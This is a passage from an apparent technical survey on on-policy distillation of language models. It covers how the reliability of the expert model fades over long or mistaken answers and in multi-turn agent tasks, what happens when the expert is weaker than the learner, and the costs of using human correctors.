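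The expert's advantage also fades as the learner's text gets longer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took answers of more than 16,000 tokens and had the expert continue them from different points. The expert's continuations were more accurate than the learner's by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. It became unstable with limits of 10,000 and 15,000, and at 15,000 the instability began at the end of the answers and spread backward.

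Incorrect attempts are a particular problem. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the later the expert takes over an incorrect attempt, the more its accuracy drops, and the drop is marked. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a capable learner that trained only on problems it was failing. Its divergence from the expert fell during training, but so did its accuracy on other problems. The learner was getting better at matching how the expert continues a mistaken argument, which is different from learning to avoid the mistake.

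Agents face the same difficulty on every turn. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and found that the divergence grew with each turn. For learners with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it also kept rising during training, and their success rates fell to almost zero. Compounding error had led them into histories where the expert's scores were no longer reliable.

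Wang, Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to start with short stretches of the task and gradually lengthen them. The learner either attempts only the first few turns or finishes a task that the expert has started. Across three sets of agent tasks, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter learner's average success rate from 0.2% to about 19%, compared with 30% for the expert. A 4-billion-parameter learner, which hadn't collapsed, improved by at most 2 percentage points.

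*O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty only to the first 20% of each answer. In its tests, the two models' most probable tokens then also overlapped more in the remaining 80%. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the expert to reach correct solutions from the learner's unfinished text.

Some bad scores arise simply because the learner and the expert divide the same marker into different tokens, so the expert gives a low probability to text it would have written itself. When Fu and colleagues ignored such markers, the learner's average mathematics score rose from 36.4% to 40.7%.

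### An expert weaker than the learner

Copying a weaker expert can undo what a learner has gained from reward. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version back into it. The model lost almost all of its gains, as the objective predicts. More surprisingly, distilling from a 7-billion-parameter expert that scored slightly higher than the learner lowered its performance to the same level. The researchers conclude that the two experts, which came from the same model family, had nearly the same preferences on the learner's text. An expert's higher test score therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will improve by copying it.

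A learner can also outperform its expert. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 121 household tasks that the expert had failed in ten tries each. One learner succeeded 20.7% of the time and the expert 6.6%. But choosing tasks that the expert had failed biases the comparison toward the learner. On tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the learner and expert were almost level, at 77.6% and 76.9%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the case where the expert is weaker than the learner. It uses two versions of the expert, from before and after reinforcement learning, so that the learner can pick up what that training changed without copying the expert's other behavior.

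### If the expert is a person

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large project in which people correct an agent being trained to operate computers through their screens. At each step, the latest model proposes actions with its reasoning, and an annotator accepts one or substitutes a better one. The corrections therefore concern situations that the current model's actions helped create.

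The first obstacle to using human experts is the labor required. Lauffer and colleagues collected about 1,200 usable corrections for their larger learner. If a programmer needed half an hour for each, the corrections would take 600 hours of skilled work, and a second round would take another 600. On-policy distillation from a human is not feasible, because nobody can state a probability for every token in thousands of answers. A model trained to imitate the expert's work could supply the probabilities, but it would be least reliable in situations that work didn't cover.

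A person's recorded actions also lack the reasoning that a language model needs to learn. The UI-TARS-2 team tried to add this reasoning afterwards but found that annotators' original thoughts were nearly impossible to reconstruct, so it had annotators think aloud while they worked. *UI-Mate* (2026) keeps the person's actions fixed and has another model write the reasoning for them, and the learner imitates both.

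Speed matters less than it does in driving, because most software tasks can wait while someone thinks. Reading is the slow part, since a programmer who takes over on turn 30 has to work out what the agent has tried and which files it has changed. Knowing when people want to step in could save some of this effort. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 web tasks that people worked on with an agent and trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Users rated an agent with these predictions 36.8% more useful. This result concerns collaboration and doesn't show how much an agent would learn from the interventions.

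When the agent is better at the task than the person, copying the person's corrections is likely to make it worse, just as copying a weaker model does. A test can prevent some of this damage if the program runs both the person's continuation and the agent's from the same point and trains on whichever scores higher, much as the simulator selected repairs in *LLM4Cov*. Without a test, the person has to judge work they couldn't have done themselves, though they may still recognise a bad result. RLIF's robots learned to outperform poor experts using only the timing of the experts' takeovers, but this worked only because the experts tended to take over when the robots made real mistakes.

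Corrections about what the user wants are different. An agent may be better than its user at comparing flights, but the user still knows best whether an early departure is worth the saving.
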